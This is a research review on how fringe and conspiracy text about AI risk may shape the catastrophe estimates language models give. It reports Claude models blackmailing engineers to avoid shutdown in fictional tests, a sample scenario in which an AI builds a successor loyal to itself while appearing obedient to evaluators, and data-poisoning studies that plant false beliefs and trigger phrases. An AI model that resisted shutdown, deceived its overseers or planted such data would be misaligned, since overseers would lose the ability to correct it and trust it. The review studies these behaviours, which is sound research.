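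This is strong evidence against a simple credibility discount. If a model absorbs a plausible claim even from documents labeled false, a conspiracy site's reputation probably won't make it believe the opposite. Many experts consider AI catastrophe possible, so it is closer to the plausible facts in this experiment than to the absurd ones. The comparison is limited because the team did not imitate conspiracy sites and trained a finished assistant briefly on a very large dose of one claim. Fringe warnings about AI make up a tiny part of a pretraining corpus and compete there with text that disputes them. The number of documents also mattered, since models usually came to believe a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 of them.

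Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found that training on false documents can change a model's direct answers much more than its choices in a related task. They trained eight models on false documents about capital cities and compared them with models trained on matching true documents. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, the false documents increased choices based on the false answer by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Slocum and colleagues had found that false beliefs carried over well into related tasks, so how far such beliefs spread may depend on the documents and the task.

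A model's stated probability of AI catastrophe is a direct answer, the kind of output that false documents changed most. If researchers found that fringe text had altered this probability, they could not assume that it had also altered how the model gives advice or writes policy. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020. The models said that police had arrested people for arson even when they no longer repeated the posts' inflated number of arrests. A model trained on conspiracy posts about AI might likewise repeat the general idea of a threat after losing the details that would identify it as a conspiracy theory.

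### The persona hypothesis

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different account of how models handle unreliable text. Many different writers and organizations produce the text on the web, and those that are usually truthful tend to share features, such as a formal style and agreement about certain facts. According to the hypothesis, a model groups these sources into a truthful "persona" and less truthful ones into another. It then infers from a prompt which persona would be writing and continues accordingly, so its truthfulness depends partly on which persona it imitates.

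Their evidence came mainly from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. They gave the questions to Alpaca, an early AI assistant, and trained a simple program to predict from its internal activity, before it began to answer, whether the answer would be truthful. The program scored about 65% on F1, a measure of accuracy, which was better than guessing. So the question had already influenced whether the model would answer truthfully.

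The team then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39.0% of its answers truthful before this training and 74.4% after. Training on untruthful answers reduced the figure to 9.8%. Training on ordinary quiz questions gave no improvement, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain. Because the training supplied no facts useful for the test, the team argued that the training had moved the model toward a truthful persona the model had already learned.

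Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to say no. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share of truthful answers only from 54.2% to 59.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the features marking the truthful persona could be superficial.

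They supported the hypothesis with an artificial world in which invented speakers wrote arithmetic equations. Each operation had a true and a false meaning. In one version, the same speakers were truthful about almost every operation, and the model correctly extended a speaker's truthfulness to operations it had not seen that speaker use. In another version, each speaker was truthful about a different set of operations, and the model did not extend truthfulness in this way. Real sources probably fall between these extremes, since a site that spreads falsehoods about vaccines may still report sports results correctly.

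In this artificial world, the team could also read both the true and the false answer from the model's internal activity, whichever kind of speaker it was imitating. The model seemed to compute both answers and then choose one. A model could likewise learn what conspiracy sites claim about AI and what researchers claim without mixing the two. An assistant that developers have trained to be truthful would then answer as the researchers do, and fringe text would have no effect on its stated belief, as in the 25% result in the Bayesian example.

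The hypothesis predicts a discount only if the model has learned that truthful writers do not make the claim of catastrophe, so that the claim itself marks the untruthful persona. The subject would be a poor mark in the invented corpus, where only 3% of the documents about it are on fringe sites. A phrase such as "depopulation agenda" would be a much better one. The more likely result is that a model treats a question containing such a phrase differently from a neutral question about the same risk.

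Later work supports part of the hypothesis and changes another part. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that models learn to separate true from false because false statements tend to occur together. In a text that calls the moon landing a hoax, a model can predict better by raising the probability of a claim that the earth is flat. They trained very small models on pairs of statements that were either both true or both random. The models first memorized individual facts and then, more slowly, learned to represent whether a text was truthful. Joshi and colleagues had left open which features define a persona, and others had linked it to style. The training data in this study had no stylistic clues, so models can also learn to represent truthfulness from facts alone.

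The team also calculated how much this knowledge is worth to a model. If a fraction $\rho$ of the texts is true and there are very many possible false statements, knowing whether a text is true reduces the loss on its second fact by

$$H(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. If unreliable text makes up a small part of a corpus, a model gains little on average by keeping track of it. The models could still learn the distinction then, and the simplest one learned it even when every training text was true.

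The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker than it looks. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so a strike that the article correctly says did not happen would be labeled false. A better test would use statements that fact-checkers have rated.

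In these small models, "true" also means whatever claim about a subject appears most often in the training data. For a question such as whether AI will escape human control, the nearest equivalent is the prevailing opinion in the data, so a model that tracked truth in this sense would follow that opinion whether or not it was right.

### Sources named in the prompt

When a prompt names a source, the model does not have to guess it from the style. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight assistants two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. They first recorded how likely each model was to choose each version when the tables had no source. Then they attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed. They presented each of the 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders, because models often favor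 whichever option comes first.

The models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individual people and social media users. Their rankings had an average agreement of 0.74 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and to social media users with more followers. The order stayed much the same when the models had the option of saying that the question had no answer.

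All 13 models also favored a table attributed to any of these sources, even a social media user, over one labeled as having no available source. This suggests that even a weak source adds some credibility, although the label itself may have made the unsourced table look suspicious. The experiment did not include conspiracy sites, and its conflicting facts were equally plausible. The team notes that models might respond differently to other conflicts, such as between accounts of the moon landing and conspiracy theories about it.

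Repetition could reverse the order. When two social media users each supplied a copy of the same table, all the models switched from the government's version to theirs, and the preference shifted by an average of 33.9 points. The shift was almost as large, at 30.0 points, when one user supplied both copies. But when the prompt listed two users above a single table, the models still preferred the government's version, and the shift was only 6.2 points. The models therefore responded much more to repeated text than to the number of users who agreed. Telling them to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

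Under Bayes' rule, a second copy of a claim from the same source should leave the odds unchanged because it adds no information, but these models treated it as strong new evidence. If a web search returns the same alarming story about AI from several conspiracy sites, the repetition may raise an assistant's stated belief in the story more than the sites' poor reputation lowers it.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, included sources that resemble fringe web content, such as documents in the style of the message board 4chan and rambling, conspiratorial texts with no author. They told each model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if it had no reliable information. When the only relevant document was in the style of 4chan, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, still used it to answer 99.5% and 99.2% of the time, respectively. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did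 better, at 37.3%.

The results were different when a reliable document contradicted the one from 4chan. GPT-4o failed to give the reliable answer in 10% to 13% of cases, and o3 in only 1% to 3%. The models could recognize the better source, but they did not reject the worse one when it was the only one they had. In one case, Gemini noted in its reasoning that a fan fiction story was not a factual source, then included a government grant program from the story in its summary. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

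Similar writing styles made the task harder. On pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, GPT-4o's failure rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents. Ahdritz and Kleiman think labeling training text with its web address might help, since models otherwise depend mainly on superficial style. Such labels could also make a credibility discount more likely, since a model could more easily connect claims about AI with particular sites.

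None of these experiments tested whether an unreliable source can lower belief in a claim that a reliable source also makes. A researcher could test this without training any models, by adapting the earlier three-model comparison to three prompts. The first prompt would contain a newspaper's warning about AI catastrophe. The second would add a separate warning from a conspiracy site, and the third would attribute that added warning to a second newspaper instead. As in the earlier comparison, the result would count as a discount only if adding the conspiracy site's warning lowered the probability the model stated.

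The results of such a test might apply to only one version of a model, because further training can change how it treats sources. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference between sources. Training can also increase trust. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt? (2026)* describes models trained to accept statements inside a special tag. When a user disputed a false statement in the tag, the trained models maintained it in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. A developer could therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse what a model had learned from the web about how to treat sources.

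## What controlled training experiments show about AI discourse

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained four models from scratch on corpora that differed only in their text about AI, then tested how the models behaved. Their results are the best evidence so far that text about AI can change the behavior of models trained on it. But a model's behavior may reveal little about its estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

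The experiment tested an idea called self-fulfilling misalignment. When a prompt tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what that character would do, based on the AI characters in its training data. If most of those characters deceive people or resist being switched off, the model may behave the same way. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) warned that even a blog post predicting that powerful AI will have bad goals could make a model more likely to adopt them.

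### How the experiment worked

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and cost about $35,000 to train. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining added 50 billion more. The team trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, it removed everything its blocklist flagged, about 9% of the pretraining data, and repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total the same.

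The other two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents written by existing language models. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens. In one model's documents, AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and acted against their developers' wishes. The other model's documents showed AI systems acting well when faced with the same kinds of choice, and explained why they had avoided the alternative.

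To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI has to design its successor and has found techniques that could give the successor either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The aligned answer is to pass on the developers' goals, even though the AI's own preferences may not survive. The misaligned answer is to make the successor loyal to the AI while making it look obedient to evaluators.

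The team asked every question in eight formats (four wordings, each with the answers in both orders) and averaged the results to offset any preference for the first answer.

The team based 2,671 of the questions on blog posts, essays, podcasts and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control. For each of these questions, it generated about 2,800 documents of each kind. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they show whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the synthetic text.

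### What the base models chose

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI discourse removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the textbook questions. Those questions may still have been quite similar to the documents, because both drew on AI safety writing and covered many of the same risks.

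The documents about misaligned AI had a much smaller effect. They raised misaligned choices by 6 percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions. The team trained each model only once because of the cost, so a difference this small could be due to chance. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% doesn't show that a model is inclined to misbehave.

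The comparison between filtered and unfiltered text is the most relevant to the ordinary web because it involves no synthetic documents. Removing AI discourse cut misaligned choices by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. But the blocklist removed research, news, fiction and technical writing together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Conspiracy posts about scheming AI and safety researchers' papers are both possible contributors.

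The timing of the documents also made a large difference. The team trained further versions that received synthetic text only in midtraining, or only in a short final stage of 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. These versions got about a tenth as much synthetic text as the main models, yet their behavior changed more. Documents about misaligned AI raised the rate of misaligned choices on the article questions to 67% when added in midtraining and 74% when added in the final stage. On the textbook questions, the rates were 60% and 68%. Documents about aligned AI in the final stage cut the rate to below 1% on both sets.

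If text seen later in training generally has more influence, fringe pages have relatively less, because they reach a model mostly through the web crawl used for pretraining, while developers choose midtraining text more selectively. This is an inference, because no one seems to have counted fringe pages in midtraining data.

In a separate test, the team added 5,219 stories that place well-behaved AI systems in classic fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The stories were much less effective than the targeted documents, even though they contained about 880 million tokens. One explanation the team offers is that most of the text in fiction is about plot, scenery and other characters. A long conspiracy post that mentions a sinister AI in passing might have little effect for the same reason.

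### What post-training changed

All four models then went through the same post-training, which followed most of the Olmo 3 recipe but left out the final stage of rewarded tasks. The next table covers the article questions. In the last column, the prompt told the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training text | Before post-training | After, no added instruction | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
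|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| AI discourse removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 13% | 9% |

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 points to 4 when the prompt gave no added instruction, but widened to 10 when the prompt said "You are an AI assistant." That sentence raised the unfiltered model's rate of misaligned choices from 35% to 41%, while the filtered model's rate stayed at 31%. On the textbook questions, the unfiltered model's rate rose from 29% to 39%. These results fit the idea that ordinary web text had taught the model to associate the label "AI" with bad behavior, and that post-training had only partly removed the association.

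The most surprising result came from the model trained on documents about misaligned AI. Its misaligned choices fell from 51% to 27%, below the level of the filtered model, which had seen almost no text about AI. The team suggests that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. But this explanation may be incomplete, because the model's misaligned choices had already begun to fall early in midtraining, while it was still receiving the documents at the same rate. The team could not explain that drop. Late exposure had no such benefit, and the versions that received the documents in midtraining or the final stage still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training.

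Something similar could happen with conspiracy theories about AI, though no one has tested this. A model that has seen many of them may represent them more distinctly, which would make it easier to steer the model away from them in post-training. The model might then dismiss claims written in the style of conspiracy theories without becoming more skeptical of sober warnings.

The model trained on documents about aligned AI got slightly worse, going from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly concerned users asking for harmful material rather than AI systems that deceive or seek power.

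The differences between the models persisted after further training on 728 million tokens of unrelated quiz questions and computer code. But when the team trained the models on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, regardless of what they had learned about AI in pretraining.

### Why this does not measure belief in AI risk

None of the 4,174 questions were about how likely or how serious an AI catastrophe would be. A model could choose the aligned action every time and still give a high probability of catastrophe, just as a responsible safety researcher can expect other people's AI systems to behave badly.

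In a check of the team's questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could predict how a misaligned AI would act without choosing to act that way itself. It picked the misaligned action 99% of the time when the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would choose, but less than 1% of the time when the prompt told it to be helpful, harmless and honest.

The four models' answers about AI risk are therefore hard to predict. The filtered model was trained on few warnings, so it might give a low probability of catastrophe, or it might generalize from what it learned about other technologies. Documents about aligned AI could make a catastrophe seem less likely because the AI systems in them behave well, or more likely because the documents often describe a harmful action and explain why it would be tempting.

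The experiment also did not test whether a warning has a different effect when it comes from an unreliable source. Both sets of synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, but the team did not compare these forms with one another or attribute any documents to conspiracy sites.

The team released its models, so other researchers could easily fill part of this gap by asking each model for the probability of an AI catastrophe and comparing the answers. That would test the effect of AI discourse in general, but testing the effect of the warnings' credibility would still require the three-model comparison of fringe, credible and omitted warnings. Researchers could run that comparison in a short final training stage like the one described above, which used about 0.2% as many tokens as a full training run.

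A short final stage would still poorly imitate fringe pages scattered across a whole pretraining corpus, and full pretraining experiments may become rarer. The organization behind *Alignment Pretraining* wrote in *Announcing Geodesic Research* that it is moving away from full pretraining runs because midtraining "can do the job".

### Larger models and more realistic tests

The models in the experiment were small, and two-choice questions are a simple test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) used the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One version trained on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through math and programming problems. OpenAI left out safety training so it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

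On the original two-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic tests, the effect mostly disappeared. In conversations, the versions trained on documents about aligned AI and about misaligned AI behaved about equally well on most tests, and at least as well as the version trained on neither. On agentic tasks, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. In one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about aligned AI.

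OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behavior later. If so, the effect comes partly from mentioning a subject at all, regardless of how the stories end. The same could be true of AI catastrophe, since articles that mock the warnings also make the subject more familiar. But OpenAI used only about 340 million tokens of synthetic text and acknowledges that this may have been too little.

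Anthropic has had better results with its own documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. The team concluded that where safety training had left gaps, the model fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining, probably including many from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's written principles for the model) and on stories about admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

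*Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) tested similar documents on a 120-billion-parameter model. Blackmail was about 18 points lower than in a model that had not seen the documents, and the difference lasted through later training. Right after midtraining, the model also did better when a user put pressure on it or when its values conflicted, but these advantages disappeared after post-training.

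*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical post-training can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they trained on first. Earlier text might therefore also lead two assistants with the same post-training to talk differently about AI risk, though the study concerned values rather than forecasts.

These experiments make it plausible that text about AI can have a lasting effect on an assistant. The effect seems to depend heavily on the training documents and the test, so a result on two-choice questions is weak evidence about other kinds of answers.

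### How small a share of the data can matter

Synthetic documents made up 1% of the training text in *Alignment Pretraining*, probably far more than fringe writing about AI does in an ordinary corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that a smaller share can change what a model states as fact. They replaced 0.1% of the training data with text designed to manipulate the models, which had 604 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens.

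In the part of the study on beliefs, the team planted wrong answers to 50 factual comparisons, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. It also planted a preference for one product in each of 50 competing pairs. The team wrote 50 questions about every comparison, used 40 in training and kept 10 for testing. After post-training, it checked whether each model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative.

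Models trained on the planted text favored the planted answers more often than models trained on clean data, for both facts and products. One 7-billion-parameter model generated the false claim that Texas is smaller than California, along with false areas for both states.

Each false belief was backed by even less than 0.1% of the training data. If the team divided the planted text evenly among at least 50 comparisons, each comparison accounted for no more than about 0.002%. In the invented corpus used earlier to illustrate lift, fringe documents about AI catastrophe make up 0.006% of all documents. Fringe text may therefore not be too rare to matter.

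The result may not apply directly to conspiracy sites, however, because the planted texts were conversations between a user and an assistant, like the test itself, whereas a web page would have to influence a model's answers less directly. For each comparison, all the planted texts also gave the same answer, while web pages contain conflicting views about AI risk. Zhang and colleagues found that an even smaller share, 0.001%, could make a model produce gibberish in response to a secret trigger phrase, but they did not test whether that share could change a model's beliefs.

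The planted text moved the models toward what it asserted. If warnings on fringe sites worked the same way, they would raise a model's stated probability of catastrophe rather than lower it by making the risk seem less credible.

### The dispute over removing AI safety text

If text about misaligned AI makes models behave worse, developers could remove it from the training data. The fall in misaligned choices from 45% to 31% is the best evidence for doing so. TurnTrout argues that it would be darkly ironic if people's worries about evil AI helped create it, so the leading developers should act quickly if tests confirm the effect.

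Some people feared that this argument would discourage public discussion of the risks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, commented on the essay that "the point to intervene is in the AIs, not in the human discourse". Turner added a notice agreeing that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions. He also doubted that self-censorship could make a difference in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

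AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that the effect is probably minor, because post-training shapes a model's behavior much more than pretraining does. The group, which also published *AI 2027*, notes that Claude acts like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, even though the web is full of stories about murderous machines. If the effect did prove important, the group would want developers to clean their data rather than ask everyone to stop writing about dangerous AI.

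The experiments only partly support this view. Post-training narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, and OpenAI found little lasting effect on realistic tests. But pretraining also mattered, because the model trained on documents about aligned AI still behaved much better than the others after identical post-training.

Another objection is that filtering would leave models ignorant of the risks. Raemon, a commenter on Turner's essay, hopes to use moderately superhuman AI to help align far more capable systems, and does not see how it could do that without knowing how alignment can fail. Turner replied that he is concerned that training on the statement that AIs deceive might make a model more likely to deceive, and that he does not aim to keep models ignorant of deception. On this view, a model could learn about the danger in some other way. That may be possible, but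 a keyword filter cannot separate knowledge of a failure from an expectation that the model itself will fail.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues say they do not expect to recommend removing AI discourse from pretraining data. They expect that a model trained without it would reason much worse about AI, which could harm both automated safety research and the advice models give to policymakers and the public. Their results suggest that adding documents about aligned AI is a better option. Adding them to unfiltered text cut misaligned choices to 9% in the base model, and filtering the text as well cut them to 4%. After post-training, with no added instruction, the filtered version made slightly more misaligned choices than the unfiltered one, 16% compared with 13%. The researchers concluded that such small benefits do not justify the work of filtering or the risk of losing useful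 data. They still see a case for removing some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

Filtering could also change which sources teach a model about AI catastrophe. The blocklist catches sober warnings that name AI companies or safety organizations but can miss conspiracy posts that never mention AI. The filtered corpus would contain far fewer warnings, but a larger share of those left might come from fringe sites.

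Site owners could have a similar effect without any action by developers. Another commenter on Turner's essay urged websites that discuss misalignment to block the crawlers that collect training data. If safety researchers did this, they would add to an imbalance, since reputable news sites already block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do.

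## What models say about the probability of AI catastrophe

A credibility discount would matter mainly if it changed how models answer questions about AI risk. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 models how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and their typical answer was 10%. The typical AI researcher had answered 5% to the same question, so the models do not dismiss the danger as a fringe idea. Fringe text may still have lowered the models' answers, but nobody knows what they would have said without it.

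### One question to 241 models

The models came from 33 developers, and Kauk accessed them all through OpenRouter, a service that offers access to many companies' systems. The question was taken word for word from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model had to give a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely cause and a short explanation. None could search the web. Kauk put the question to each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from none to maximum, and averaged the answers, at a total cost of about $35.

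| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models agreed with one another far more closely than the researchers did, and Kauk warns that the models may convey a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among people. Averaging the five runs slightly exaggerates the agreement, because only about 54% of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest came from differences between runs. This effect is too small to explain why the researchers' answers were five times as spread out as the models' answers.

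More expensive models gave higher estimates. Kauk used price as a rough guide to capability and calculated that a typical model's estimate rises from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Estimates from newer models varied less than those from older ones but were not higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points among later ones.

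Longer reasoning hardly changed a model's best guess, but it widened the range. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper end was 1.5 points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting.

Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than models from American developers. Their odds were about 25% higher, so if an American model answered 10%, a Chinese one would answer about 12%. The evidence for this difference is weak, since a joint test of all the regions fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.069).

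The models agreed most about the cause. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, competition between developers or countries in 10%, organizational failures in 1%, and malicious use almost never. The description of malicious use mentioned propaganda, censorship and surveillance, so it was the option closest to the story of an elite plot. The models' usual answer therefore matches safety researchers' warnings about misalignment. But Kauk took all four options from Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of AI risks, so a model inclined toward a conspiracy explanation had little opportunity to give one.

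### Whether the answers fit a discount

If fringe sources had destroyed the credibility of claims about AI catastrophe, models would presumably give it a probability near zero. Only one model in twenty gave a probability below 3.5%. This is good evidence that fringe sources have not made models dismiss the danger outright, at least when the question is neutral and academic.

A smaller discount is harder to rule out. The median model's estimate was twice the median researcher's, but the models' mean was six percentage points below the researchers' mean of 16.2%, which a minority of very high estimates pulled up. The means are consistent with a discount, and the medians with fringe text raising belief. Neither comparison can show whether a discount exists, because that requires comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the fringe text and one without.

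If a model answers 10%, the same model trained without fringe text might have answered 14% (fringe text lowered the estimate), 7% (fringe text raised it) or 10% (fringe text had no effect). Kauk's results would be the same in all three cases.

Comparing the 241 models with one another helps only slightly. Most of them were probably trained on similar web crawls, so a discount could affect nearly all of them and leave the differences between them unchanged. More expensive models give higher estimates, which is weak evidence against a discount. In the experiments on source credibility, larger models more strongly preferred text that looked reliable. If that preference produced a discount, expensive models, which tend to be larger, should give lower estimates. However, a model that is better at judging sources might also give more weight to researchers' warnings, and expensive models differ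 from cheap ones in many other ways.

Newer models do not give lower probabilities of catastrophe than older ones. They might if the growing number of reputable news sites that block AI crawlers had led models to discount AI risk more. This evidence is also weak, since developers can keep using older crawls.

Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, including published polls of experts. In 18% of the explanations, the model used a word such as "survey", "expert" or "forecaster". This figure is only a rough guide to how often models repeat published estimates, because a model could write that experts disagree without relying on any particular number, or repeat a number without giving its source.

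Copying alone can't fully explain the models' answers, because the best-known answer to this exact question is 5%. The models may have combined it with the higher figures that some prominent researchers give, or settled on 10% because it is a round number. If they do rely on published estimates, fringe text has little chance to affect this answer. It could have more influence on answers to questions that no survey has asked, such as how a government should divide a budget between AI safety and preparing for pandemics. This is conjecture, but it means a finding of no discount on Kauk's question might not apply to the advice models give.

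### Prompts, post-training and belief

Kauk used a single English prompt, and its details may have affected the answers. The researchers in 2023 saw the question without Kauk's list of causes. But the models received the whole prompt, including descriptions of AI systems that seek power or pretend to be under control, which might make a catastrophe seem more likely. Testing the prompt without the list, or in Chinese, would show how much the wording matters.

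Other research suggests that some answers are easier to shift than others. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Telling a model "You are an AI agent" or "You are a philosopher" did not change its scores. But a 171-word prompt about mindfulness and boundless care made the models rate the world as safer, with a medium-sized effect.

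The same study shows why post-training complicates the search for a discount. All eight models were assistants, and on average they described the world as less good and less safe than people do. The base model Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range for "good" and "safe", but the assistant Meta made from it scored significantly lower on both. Post-training apparently made the model's stated view of the world bleaker.

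The questionnaire did not measure views on AI risk, and the result comes from only one pair of models. But if post-training can have such an effect, it could also raise a model's stated probability of catastrophe and hide a discount caused by pretraining. Kauk selected models for chat, following instructions and reasoning, so the survey can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Asking base models the question would be a useful first step, although they often need examples before they answer in the right format.

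Developers' interests might have the opposite effect. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study that fixed its methods in advance, found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tend to discuss their own makers' controversies more favorably than those of other companies. A warning that AI could kill everyone reflects badly on every developer. If models played down that warning for the same reason, the result would look like a credibility discount, but conspiracy sites would not be the cause.

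Kauk also cautions that model outputs are not beliefs. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a limited sense, in which a model believes something to the extent that treating it as a believer helps predict its behavior. By that standard, one answer of 10% is weak evidence of belief. A researcher would also need to check whether the model acts as if the risk were 10%, because in Tian and Rizoiu's study, false documents changed direct answers far more than choices in a related game.

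### The dispute over the human benchmark

The claim that models give higher risk estimates than researchers depends on what researchers think, and people disagree about how to measure that. The figures in Kauk's comparison come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). In the fall of 2023, they invited everyone they could contact who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. Each participant received one of three versions of the question about extinction or severe disempowerment.

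| Wording | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Researchers who were asked about extinction from loss of control gave a higher median than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. This is odd because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The models' 10% equals the researchers' median for the narrower question and is double their median for the broader one.

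Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording can strongly influence answers. They cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of very unlikely events. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defense of the survey by the organization that ran it, one example was the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning.

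Some critics object to asking the question at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions in which participants had to assume that developers will eventually build a machine better than people at every task. The question that Kauk borrowed does not contain that assumption. But Dietterich also argued that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence, and that objection applies equally when the question is put to models.

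Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained that it did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that it left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

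The critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts convincingly replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. Participants who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines also had a median of 5%, so worried researchers can't explain the result. But this finding also supports another of Dietterich's complaints, that most participants had not carefully analyzed the risk. If people who have hardly considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be a conventional answer for something that seems unlikely but possible.

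A rival survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), instead asked researchers to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. The team at University College London collected its data in the summer of 2024 and analyzed 4,260 responses. Only 3% of those who answered this question named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%. The team concluded that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, and criticized Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future.

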